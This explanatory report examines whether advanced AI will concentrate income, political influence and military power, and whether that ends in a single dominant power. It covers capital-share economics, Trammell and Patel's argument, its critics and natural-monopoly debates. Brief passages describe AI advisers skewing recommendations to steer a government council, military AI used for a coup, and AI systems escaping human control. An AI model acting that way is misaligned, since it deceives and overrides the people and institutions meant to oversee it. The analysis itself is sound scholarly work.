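# Whether advanced AI will concentrate wealth and power, and whether that ends in a single dominant power

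## The argument and the terms it uses

AI-driven concentration of power is the possibility that machines able to do most human work will leave income, political influence and armed force in far fewer hands than hold them today. Economists mostly come to the subject through wages and ownership. Philosophers and researchers on AI risk have tended to start from the far end, a world with one dominant power. The longest version of the argument joins the two and has five steps:

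1. AI weakens the earning power of the middle class.
2. Income moves to the few who own the technology.
3. The owners turn their wealth into political and military power.
4. The few powerful actors become one.
5. That one stays in place.

The argument's opening steps are the popular ones. Anseel, in *Will AI make a few people much richer, but most people poorer?*, quotes Mo Gawdat, a former executive at Google X, who predicts that everyone outside the top 0.1 per cent will be "a peasant", and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects AI to enrich a few people and impoverish most. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe the third step as a cycle. High inequality gives elites more influence and feeds corruption and populism, which weakens democracy and leaves it less able to limit inequality.

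The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho comes closest to a scholarly statement of the whole chain in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear their rivals give AI companies their own legal regime. The companies use that advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics. Because of security concerns, they then become public-private partnerships inside the security state, able to punish a country or a firm by cutting off its access to critical applications. Carvalho calls the outcome a tail risk and adds that this mechanism depends on how well the leading companies can keep competitors from catching up cheaply. He places the resulting giants mainly in the United States and China, so his chain reaches the third step and leaves the fourth open.

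William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that, in the extreme, almost all global power could go to "a single country, a single company, or even just one person". *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, cautions that whoever captured one institution would still be far from total control, because no institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government.

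### How one step can hold while the next fails

Suppose five companies in a country sell AI systems that do the work of bookkeepers, translators, paralegals and programmers. Pay in those jobs halves, so the first step has happened. But a public fund owns all five companies, and every citizen has an equal share in the fund. Households, including those whose pay fell, receive the profits as dividends, so no small group of owners gets rich and the second step doesn't happen.

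If five families owned the companies instead, income would move to them, as the second step requires. But if parliament taxed them at 80 per cent and commanded the army, the families would be extremely rich and run nothing except their companies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected something similar in a comment on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets to confiscation by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions.

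Suppose instead that the families take power from parliament. They fund the political parties, own the news outlets and equip private drone forces. But no family can beat the other four, and whenever one pulls ahead, the rest join against it. That could go on for a very long time without the fourth step happening.

In the final hypothetical case, the fourth step of the argument holds but the fifth fails. One family wins and disarms the others. Its head dies, two heirs fight over the succession, and the engineers who maintain the drones take sides. Ten years later, the country has two rulers.

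Later steps in the chain can also happen without all the earlier ones. 80,000 Hours describes an automated military coup, in which somebody who controls enough military AI systems uses them to take over a state. That requires neither a decline in middle-class pay nor a great fortune. The fifth step can also follow directly from the third, because five families in a stable balance may last longer than one family alone. So whether the evidence on wages is weak or strong, a reader still has to assess the later steps separately, including the rise of a single ruler.

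### Income, wealth and the two shares

Income is what a person receives over a period, such as a year's wages, rent and dividends. Wealth is what the person owns at one moment, minus debts. Fortune (2026) reports Morgan Stanley figures that show how far the two can diverge. The bottom 40 per cent of American earners hold $1.7 trillion in shares and earn $1.8 trillion a year from work, so their shares are worth about one year's pay. The top 20 per cent hold $49.8 trillion in shares and earn $8.3 trillion, so theirs are worth about six years' pay. If every wage halved, the bottom group would lose half of its main source of income and have little to fall back on. The top group would also lose half its pay but would still have its shares, which may well have risen in value.

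Capital here means everything productive other than human work: machines, chips, software, buildings and land. The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners of capital. Neither share measures how equal a country is. If machines earned 95 per cent of all income and every citizen owned the same number of machines, the labour share would be 5 per cent and incomes would be almost equal. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one holder has everything. The Gini coefficient for wealth is normally much higher than the one for income.

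How far the capital share can rise depends on how easily capital replaces labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent dearer relative to capital. If the elasticity is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes, and adding capital raises the capital share. If it is below 1, they are gross complements, and adding capital lowers the capital share because labour becomes relatively scarce and workers can charge more. Full automation is the limiting case, in which machines can do every paid task at lower cost than people.

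A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. If AI turned out to be one, the second step would be easier to defend, though a monopolist in one market may still have to obey a regulator.

### Words for power

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, adapts a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, under which an actor has power to the extent that it can get the results it wants, even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI lets a single actor or a small group acquire power, the holders use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A lasting oligarchy would meet this definition, so the definition requires the fifth step of the argument but not the fourth.

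An oligarchy is rule by a few actors whose power rests on wealth. Writers often use the word more loosely. Fortune (2026), in an article on the economist Joseph Stiglitz, applies the phrase "an oligarchy with better technology" to a society in which AI enriches platform owners and takes opportunity away from the middle class. That description covers only the second step of the argument. Such a society becomes an oligarchy in the strict sense when the owners also decide what the government does.

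A hegemon is an actor so strong that the others together cannot resist it on matters it cares about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, though the holder might choose not to use it. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the time and the opponents. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction, since several states could devastate the world but could not control it.

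Bostrom's other term, the singleton, causes more confusion. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A hegemon that cannot stop a rival from emerging is therefore not a singleton, and neither is a government of the whole Earth if there are independent space colonies within reach.

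The definition doesn't specify who decides or how. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom also counts a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code requires followers to favour other followers, and they can check who complies. Once enough people have joined, the rest benefit from joining too, and if the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole world, it is a singleton with no ruler. A singleton can also contain many independent agents who pursue their own aims, as a liberal state does now. A single dominant power therefore need not be a tyrant, and the fourth step in its usual form, where a few rich actors fight or merge until one is left, is only one way a singleton could form.

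Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because political units have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, and partly because of technologies such as surveillance and AI. But his forecast includes singletons that people set up by agreement. One reason he wants a good singleton is that it could keep a single state, elite or individual from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else. A reader can therefore accept the forecast and reject the argument about wealth, or the other way round.

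Bostrom also points out that a bad singleton would face no correction from outside. By contrast, a badly run state today loses ground to its competitors, its people emigrate, ideas arrive from abroad, and neighbours sometimes invade. He is more careful about permanence than some who borrow the term, saying only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it head off internal challenges. Defining a singleton as permanent would assume the fifth step of the argument instead of supporting it. This report uses "stable concentration" to mean a distribution of power that no actor or group able to change it has reason to change, and that survives shocks and succession. It can have one member or several.

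### Who the one might be

Most discussions have five candidates in view, and each faces a different obstacle.

Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, and the worry about AI is that loyal machines could take over those jobs. If a country became dominant without such machines, that power would not pass to anyone in particular within it. In the reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, KatjaGrace granted that the United States might have dominated the world with the first atomic bombs, but observed that any small group inside the project would have found it hard to seize that dominance for itself.

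A company starts with much less wealth and power than a large state. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. Every company is also subject to some government's laws. A company that became dominant need not be an AI developer. Stead and Hobbs list the chip designer Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC among the firms on which everyone else's AI depends.

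A state already has an army and a tax base, and its obstacle to dominance is other states. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become the de facto world government without any treaty.

Carvalho's candidate is an alliance between a company and a state, which raises the question of which partner is in charge. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a firm called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a government council that controls all American AI development, and it also supplies the council's AI advisers. Over several years, those advisers skew one recommendation after another, until Apex and a second firm steer the council without having seized it, although the state still has formal authority. Real partners can also come into conflict, and Stead and Hobbs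 treat the recent dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War as an early warning.

The last candidate is the AI systems themselves, if they pursue goals of their own and escape human control. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat that case separately from human takeover. This is reasonable because whether AI systems will obey anyone is a technical question, and data about wages, shareholdings and elections have almost no bearing on it. The five-step argument assumes that AI systems will obey someone, and is about who that will be.

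### The position in late 2026

The United States and China lead in AI. The American frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) lists twelve major models that these four released from 7 October to 18 November. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts only three American champions, against a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese developers named in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* are Zhipu, DeepSeek and the maker of the Kimi models. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, given enough compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models). Open release is one channel of diffusion, the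 spread of a technology from its first holders to others by sale, imitation, leaks or independent discovery. It is unclear even to policymakers how large a lead would be decisive. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

### Five views of the chain

People who take the argument seriously fall into roughly five camps. The table gives each view in its plain form; individual writers mix them.

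| View | Steps it accepts | Where it leaves the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners of capital will receive nearly all income | 1 and 2 | Makes no claim about who governs |
| Competition and demand for human work will spread the gains | 1 at most, for some jobs and some years | Denies 2, so the later steps lose their starting point |
| One country or company could outgrow all others | 4, and often 5 | Needs no squeezed middle class, only a growth lead that widens |
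| People who are not needed will lose political power | 1 to 3, and often 5 | Does not need 4, since it could happen in many countries at once |
| Governments and rival states will prevent a single winner | Possibly 1 and 2 | Denies that companies can complete 3, or that anyone can complete 4 |

The third view relies on superexponential growth, which is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. It conflicts with the last view on the fourth step. The first and last views are compatible, and together they describe a world of huge private fortunes under several strong governments.

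## The view that owners of capital will receive nearly all income

Philip Trammell, now head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make a widely read case for this view in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They argue that after full automation, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time, or to their heirs, unless governments all over the world tax capital heavily. They examine how full automation would affect inequality, but don't predict when it will come.

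Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality grows from one generation to the next until something like a large war interrupts it, because the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. From 1980 to 2010, for example, larger American university endowments earned higher returns, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel accept that the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong that this drove inequality in the past, but that AI will make him right about the future.

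### Why accumulation used to correct itself

When a rich family saves more and buys more machines, its own income rises. But machines need people to run them, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before, and the return falls slightly for every owner. Workers are now scarcer relative to machines, so employers have to pay them more. If returns fall fast enough, the owners as a group end up with less income than before, although they own more.

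Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another well earns more but lowers the price of water a little. If all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell but collect less money for it, and the benefit goes to the people who drink it.

The amount of income the asset brings in also matters. Two private firms produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, but this barely affects the distribution of income. Capital is different because its share of national income in developed countries has been between 20 and 40 per cent. The argument therefore depends on whether that share rises or falls as owners accumulate capital, which is determined by the elasticity of substitution (σ).

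### The formula

The usual tool is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which keeps σ the same however much capital there is:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. In a competitive market, the owner of a machine earns what one more machine would add to output, and a worker earns what one more worker would add. Differentiating the function gives both amounts:

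Return on capital: r = aK^(ρ−1) × Y^(1−ρ)

Wage: w = (1 − a)L^(ρ−1) × Y^(1−ρ)

Owners together receive rK and workers together receive wL. Dividing one by the other cancels the Y terms and leaves the ratio of the capital share to the labour share:

rK/wL = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

The exponent is positive if σ is above 1 and negative if σ is below 1, which gives the rule for gross substitutes and gross complements.

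If capital's share of income is one third, owners receive 50 cents for every dollar of wages. If the ratio of capital to labor (K/L) then rises a hundredfold, the effect on that 50 cents depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ). When σ is 0.5, the exponent on K/L is −1, so the 50 cents fall to half a cent. When σ is 2, the exponent is one half, so the 50 cents rise tenfold to 5 dollars.

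| σ | Exponent | Capital share after K/L rises a hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 83% |

Even if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) were 2, the ratio of capital to labour (K/L) would have to rise about 40,000-fold to bring capital's share of income to 99 per cent. If the two are gross substitutes, capital's share rises as K/L rises, but how far it rises depends on how much capital people build.

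The capital share hasn't collapsed since 1800, even though capital per worker has grown enormously, because new technology has mostly made labour more productive. L in the formula should therefore count effective labour, so that a worker whose methods have become twice as productive counts as two workers. Effective labour and capital have grown roughly together, so the shares have stayed roughly level.

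Under full automation, the supply of labour no longer limits the growth of capital. Robots can run the factories that make robots, and owners can keep adding capital for as long as it is profitable. Trammell and Patel's argument doesn't require every job to disappear. In a note added in January 2026, they define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and every good either can technically be automated or has a close substitute that can. People might still work, and their wages might be very high.

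### A small share of a large output

High wages alongside a tiny labour share may sound contradictory. Trammell had worked through the algebra earlier in 2025, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. One of his examples is a CES function with σ equal to 2:

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

A and B measure how productive technology makes capital (K) and labour (L). When AK and BL are both 1, output is 4 and workers receive 2, or half. If AK rises to 100 while BL stays at 1, output is 121 and workers receive 11, so their pay rises more than fivefold even though their share falls to 9 per cent.

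Pay can also fall. Trammell finds that it reliably does if machines are perfect substitutes for people and something else, such as land, is in short supply, because each new robot then makes everybody a little less productive. He finds that it also falls if capital becomes so productive on its own that owners move it out of the uses that help workers. But *Resolving the Automation Paradox* estimates that labour's share of income in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise pay in the near term while cutting labour's share. That result assumes a competitive economy in which doubling all inputs doubles output.

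So income can move to owners even if the middle class doesn't get poorer in absolute terms.

### What the past shows about σ

Piketty's argument requires σ to have been above 1 for centuries, and most of the evidence is against this. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. Studies of single firms and industries also find that the return on capital falls quickly as capital becomes more plentiful. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares.

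Inventors' behaviour points the same way, since most innovations save labour. If a hundred workers and a thousand robots did the same job equally well, improving the robots by 1 per cent would be worth ten times as much as improving the workers by 1 per cent, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. If capital could already expand production without more labour, growth should also have sped up with each advance in technology, but in the frontier economies it has been roughly steady.

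According to Trammell and Patel, Piketty's only evidence against a σ below 1 comes from Britain and France. Both had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since, and their capital shares dipped, when a σ below 1 would have made them rise. But both countries regulated capital unusually heavily then, and the economist Matthew Rognlie found that the anomaly disappears after leaving out housing and correcting for depreciation and the price of capital goods. A Project Syndicate column on Piketty's critics connects Rognlie's argument to Keynes's "euthanasia of the rentier", in which abundant capital earns so little that its owners lose their power over everyone else, but the column says only that this would "perhaps" happen.

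I don't think that record counts against the forecast. σ depends on the tools in use, and all the tools that existed when economists measured it needed people somewhere in production. In June 2026, Patel interviewed Trammell and Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Trammell pointed out that nothing has yet been automated along its entire supply chain. For American computers and electronics, capital's share of income, counting all the suppliers, has stayed at around 50 per cent. If he is right about the future, capital's share should eventually rise to 100 per cent for at least some goods.

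He also conceded to Patel that even then, the effect on the capital share of the whole economy would be ambiguous. If people quickly got as much as they wanted of everything machines make, the prices of those goods could fall faster than their quantity rose, and most spending would go to things that only people can provide. A formula with a single kind of output can't show this. Ben Thompson, replying to the essay in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, expects demand for human work to last. Trammell's central prediction is that spending on human services such as singing will stay negligible because machines will keep supplying new kinds of goods, as they have since the days when a Mongolian herder could buy little besides yogurt, horses and yurts.

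### From a high capital share to a few fortunes

How much a high capital share widens inequality depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all Americans held their wealth in the same index fund, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75 as the capital share approached 1.

But the capital that poorer people own is poorly placed to benefit from advanced AI. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is housing, and a cheap house does nothing to help produce chips, robots or energy. Trammell and Patel note that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so the land under the house is a small part of what its owner paid for. Company shares are better placed, but the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly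 traded shares, while the bottom half own 1 per cent. The Gini coefficient for shares is at least 0.9.

Many of the fastest-growing companies aren't on the stock market. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Trammell and Patel think this trend will continue, because the value of such firms increasingly lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess, and only large investors can afford to investigate. Six months later, Trammell was less worried. He told Patel that it's already not that hard to buy a share of the whole economy, that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long, and that AI might make disclosure cheaper. He guessed that small investors' access would improve in the long run, which makes the argument about private markets one of the weaker parts of the case.

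The other steps in the argument don't depend on it. If everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, inequality would stop growing at an extreme level, with an income Gini of perhaps 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich save a larger fraction or earn a higher return, inequality keeps growing.

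Suppose one family earns 30 per cent a year on its wealth and another earns 25 per cent, and both reinvest everything. The ratio of their fortunes grows by 4 per cent a year (1.30/1.25 = 1.04), or about 50-fold over a century. If the first family started out ten times richer, it ends up about 500 times richer.

Differences in saving also widen wealth gaps much faster when returns are high. If two families both earn 5 per cent, and one reinvests 90 per cent of its income while the other reinvests 70 per cent, the ratio of their wealth grows by a factor of 2.6 in a century. If both earn 30 per cent, it grows by a factor of about 126.

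Until now, new founders have kept overtaking people with old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect that to end once AI systems that somebody owns do the work of entrepreneurs.

### Poor countries, heirs and patient investors

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers who could become far more productive with imported equipment and methods. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that poor countries lose this advantage when capital can replace labour. According to Trammell and Patel, incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with.

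Few poor countries could live off their natural resources. Owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own much of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's. In the interview with Patel, Trammell advised poor countries to start investing in the world economy now, through a national fund or by subsidising their citizens' investments. If returns become very high, even small savings would yield a lot.

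Young people without an inheritance can now earn wages, save part of them and retire with capital of their own. If their work had no value, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Heirs who squandered a fortune couldn't earn it back, and neither could their children. Trammell and Patel therefore expect families to make more use of trusts that keep descendants from spending the capital. Charitable foundations could also outgrow most other owners. American law makes them pay out 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were several times higher.

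The last piece concerns risk. The Kelly rule is a formula for investing that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which in practice maximises its long-run growth rate. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double or to lose half its value each year. On average it gains 25 per cent, but an investor who puts everything into it and has as many good years as bad ones ends up where she started. If she instead follows the Kelly rule, which here means keeping half her wealth in cash and rebalancing every year, she gains 50 per cent in a good year and loses 25 per cent in a bad one. Over a century with equal numbers of good and bad years, her wealth grows about 360-fold.

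Trammell and Patel report that if everybody saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, nearly all wealth eventually goes to people who invest in an approximately Kelly-like way, meaning that they take roughly the amount of risk that maximizes long-run growth. As long as some people invest this way, the probability that they own at least 99% of the world's wealth, or any other share short of all of it, approaches 1 over time. More cautious investors' wealth grows too slowly, and more reckless investors eventually lose too much. If the rich also have access to better investments, the winners come only from those who were richest at the start.

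### Taxing capital that can move

Social Europe's *Some Reflections On Thomas Piketty's 'Capital'* recounts that Piketty's book ended with a call for high top rates of income tax and a global wealth tax. Trammell and Patel's main proposal is also a global tax, levied on capital, or at least on income from capital, at rates that rise steeply with wealth. They call this essentially the only way to keep inequality of wealth and pre-tax income from becoming extreme. One common objection to redistribution would no longer apply, since nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard.

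But the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would depend mainly on saving. The harder problem is that owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. She sends all new investment to the other. At a return of 5 per cent, it takes her around a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At a return of 100 per cent, it takes less than a year. She also wouldn't need to find skilled workers there, and she might eventually be able to put the machines in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

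Large countries can still discipline tax havens. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to banks that didn't cooperate. But if capital alone produced growth, the haven that attracted the most capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel have only a tenuous hope that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

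Other taxes avoid some of these problems but don't solve the main one. Owners can't move land abroad, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which is again about 5 per cent of income. A flat tax on consumption, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, wouldn't discourage saving in an economy of this kind. But Trammell and Patel added in January 2026 that the tax wouldn't stop capital ownership from eventually becoming completely concentrated if large investors earn higher returns than small ones.

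Governments would also have to choose what to do with the revenue. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the machines. A basic income gives people cash but little control beyond their vote. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on their behalf, and "universal basic capital" gives them shares of their own. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine citizens who can physically switch off the equipment they own, much as workers can strike.

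### Albrecht's reply

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to the essay, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will push σ above 1 and raise capital's share of income. But he points out that this share could stop rising at 70 or 80 per cent. He says labour's share would fall to zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task or if capital grew without limit.

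I think only the second condition matters. When capital and labour are perfect substitutes, Trammell writes output as AK + BL, where K is capital and L is labour. Each unit of labour then adds B to output however many robots there are, so labour's share goes to zero only if capital keeps growing.

Capital will keep accumulating only if the return on the next machine covers depreciation and still leaves savers enough to make waiting worthwhile. Albrecht argues that fast progress makes this harder, because next year's chip makes this year's worth much less. If machines lose 30 per cent of their value a year and savers want 3 per cent, a machine that costs $100 must bring in at least $33 a year, however many machines already exist. Accumulation ends if a bottleneck, such as a shortage of land, pushes the return below that level.

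A hurdle of 33 per cent seems too high for the economy as a whole. Trammell and Patel cite 30 per cent as the depreciation rate for graphics chips, but the old rule of thumb for capital in general was 5 to 10 per cent, and power stations and buildings don't go out of date like chips. Obsolescence also differs from wear, because an obsolete chip still works. Its price has fallen because the same money now buys a better one, which makes it cheaper to keep accumulating capital. Albrecht himself leaves open which effect is stronger.

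His point weakens the argument about compounding more than the argument about the capital share. A capital share of 80 per cent would already be a huge change, and if σ is 2, K/L has to rise only 64-fold to bring the share there from one third. But fortunes can compound at a 30 per cent return for a century only if returns stay that high for a century. If accumulation drives returns down to 5 per cent after depreciation, the ratio between the fortunes of the two families, who saved 90 and 70 per cent of their income, grows by a factor of 2.6 over the century instead of 126.

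Albrecht also thinks the tax would hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax and the government takes half of all income from capital. Firms then have to earn 10 per cent on their machines, so they stop replacing the ones that earn less. Workers have fewer machines, and their wages fall until they have borne the whole tax. A worldwide agreement to tax capital doesn't prevent this, because people can always spend their money instead of saving it.

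This is a serious problem for a tax introduced while most people still live on wages, but much less of one in the world that Trammell and Patel are worried about. There, the return on capital stays high no matter how much capital exists, so owners can't raise it by investing less. If machines earn 20 per cent after depreciation and the state takes half, owners keep 10 per cent, which is still more than enough to make them save. They bear the tax, and the economy grows more slowly. Timing the tax is difficult, because a heavy tax on capital before full automation lowers wages, but a government that waits may find that the capital has already moved to a haven it can't pressure.

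### Many owners and no ruler

Even if every step of the argument holds, it leads to a class of owners rather than a single one. Nearly everything would go to those who start out richest, save most, invest in the right way and can bind their heirs to do the same. Patel's summary refers to descendants of "the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors", which could be thousands of families. If two of those families save and invest in the same way and earn the same return, the ratio between their fortunes never changes.

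Compounding forever would favour whichever single fortune grows fastest, but returns among the very rich are likely to differ only slightly. If two equal fortunes grow at 30 and 29.9 per cent a year, the first takes about 5,000 years to become fifty times as large as the second, and the family that owns it would have to avoid splitting it among heirs for all that time.

The capital owners who receive this income needn't be AI companies. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from the railways went to people who could ship their goods more cheaply, and relatively little to the railways' owners and engineers.

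Control of capital could become concentrated faster than ownership. If large pools of money earn higher returns than small ones, it is efficient for everyone to hand their capital to a few managers in return for a share of the profits. Trammell and Ho say that managing small investors' wealth could then be a natural monopoly. The monopoly manager would hold a lot of power, but it could be a public fund with every citizen as a beneficiary.

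Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, warn of a "capital singularity" in which financial and market power ends up with very few actors or even one. They argue instead that information is so easy to copy that only large actors can profit from it, and that any combination of these actors has more power than its members had in total. If that were always true, there would be no limit to mergers. This is a strong claim, and the mathematics of saving and returns does not support it.

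Even if one class owned nearly everything, governments would still have armies and tax collectors, and the economic argument doesn't establish whether they would keep protecting that class's property. Trammell and Patel expect very concentrated ownership of capital to bring concentrated political and military power, but they don't derive this from their economics. Imas told Patel that neither his own models nor Trammell's include any political economy.

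## The view that competition and demand for human work will spread the gains

A person can expect machines to take over a great deal of work and still doubt that their owners will end up with nearly all the income. Competition between AI companies might push prices down until most of the benefit goes to customers. Customers who save money on machine-made goods might also spend some of it on work they want a person to do. The argument from competition is mainly a reply to legal scholars and economists who think AI development is or will become a natural monopoly.

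### Why AI might be a natural monopoly

Economists test for a natural monopoly by looking at costs. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q. The cost function is subadditive if one firm can produce Q for less than two firms that divide it between them, however they divide it:

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where Q = Q1 + Q2

A large fixed cost combined with a low cost per unit favors a single firm. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to answer all the questions that customers ask in a year. One firm can serve the market for $6 billion, but two would spend $7 billion on the same answers because each has to train a model. If the models are identical, the firms also undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of answering, and neither recovers the $1 billion it spent on training.

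Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied this reasoning to foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many different uses. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, while producing one more answer costs very little. The same model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so a company that has paid for the training can move cheaply from one industry into the next. They concluded that having a single producer would be cheapest, though that producer would have a lot of market power. They expected a few leaders at the frontier and intense competition behind them.

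The other argument for monopoly is that user data reinforces a lead. A popular product collects more conversations, the company trains on them, and the improved product attracts more users. If this effect never weakened, a small early lead would become impossible to overcome. But Vipra and Korinek thought the effect was minor compared with the fixed cost of training. Gans, in *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, argues that the same loop can help a company that is behind. If the millionth conversation improves a model less than the thousandth, a challenger gains more from each new user than the leader does. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) calls the competition authorities' fears about data "unjustified and overstated".

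By November 2024, the market looked much more competitive. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 developers whose models had passed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of everything else when they first wrote on the subject 14 months earlier. They still thought one company might come to dominate the market. Many digital platforms had also gone through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few of them with monopoly profits. Each generation of models also cost more to train than the last, so a market of a given size could support fewer developers. But the market was growing too, and they couldn't tell whether it would grow faster than training costs. The journal version, Korinek and Vipra (2025), keeps the warning that economies of scale may lead to more concentration.

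### Goldstein and Salib's reply

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think these arguments are out of date. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), they start by comparing the fixed cost of training a model with the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at roughly $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5, released in August 2025, cost about $1 billion. They roughly estimate that answering all of ChatGPT's users costs $5 billion, and they put OpenAI's expected revenue in 2025 at more than $13 billion. A fixed cost of $1 billion won't keep competitors out of a market that large.

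The cost function may still be subadditive, because two firms that spend $7 billion between them cost more than one that spends $6 billion. The same would be true if training cost only $1,000. But the comparison shows that the waste may be too small to drive either firm out of the market, which matters more in practice. Lawyers also disagree about the right test for a natural monopoly. McNish (2026) complains that natural monopoly has become a "unicorn", which people can describe in theory but never find in practice, and proposes a five-part test for deciding when to regulate a product as a natural monopoly.

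The comparison also covers only one point in time. On Goldstein and Salib's figures, OpenAI's revenue leaves $8 billion after running costs, enough to train eight such models if prices don't fall. Suppose this $8 billion doubles every year while the cost of training a frontier model triples. (Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years.) After four years, there is $128 billion to cover training costs of $81 billion per model, which is enough for only one developer. If both amounts triple every year, there is still enough for eight. Training costs can't grow faster than the whole economy forever, but they could grow faster than the market for long enough to force developers out.

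Goldstein and Salib next argue that competitors don't need to match the frontier. They can follow a few months behind for much less money, partly because training methods keep improving. Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, they say, a second company could soon have built a competing line cheaply, and the railways wouldn't have been much of a natural monopoly.

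Goldstein and Salib's best example is DeepSeek's V3, from late 2024. It was far better than GPT-4, and its developers reported a training cost of just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat the result for about $5 million.

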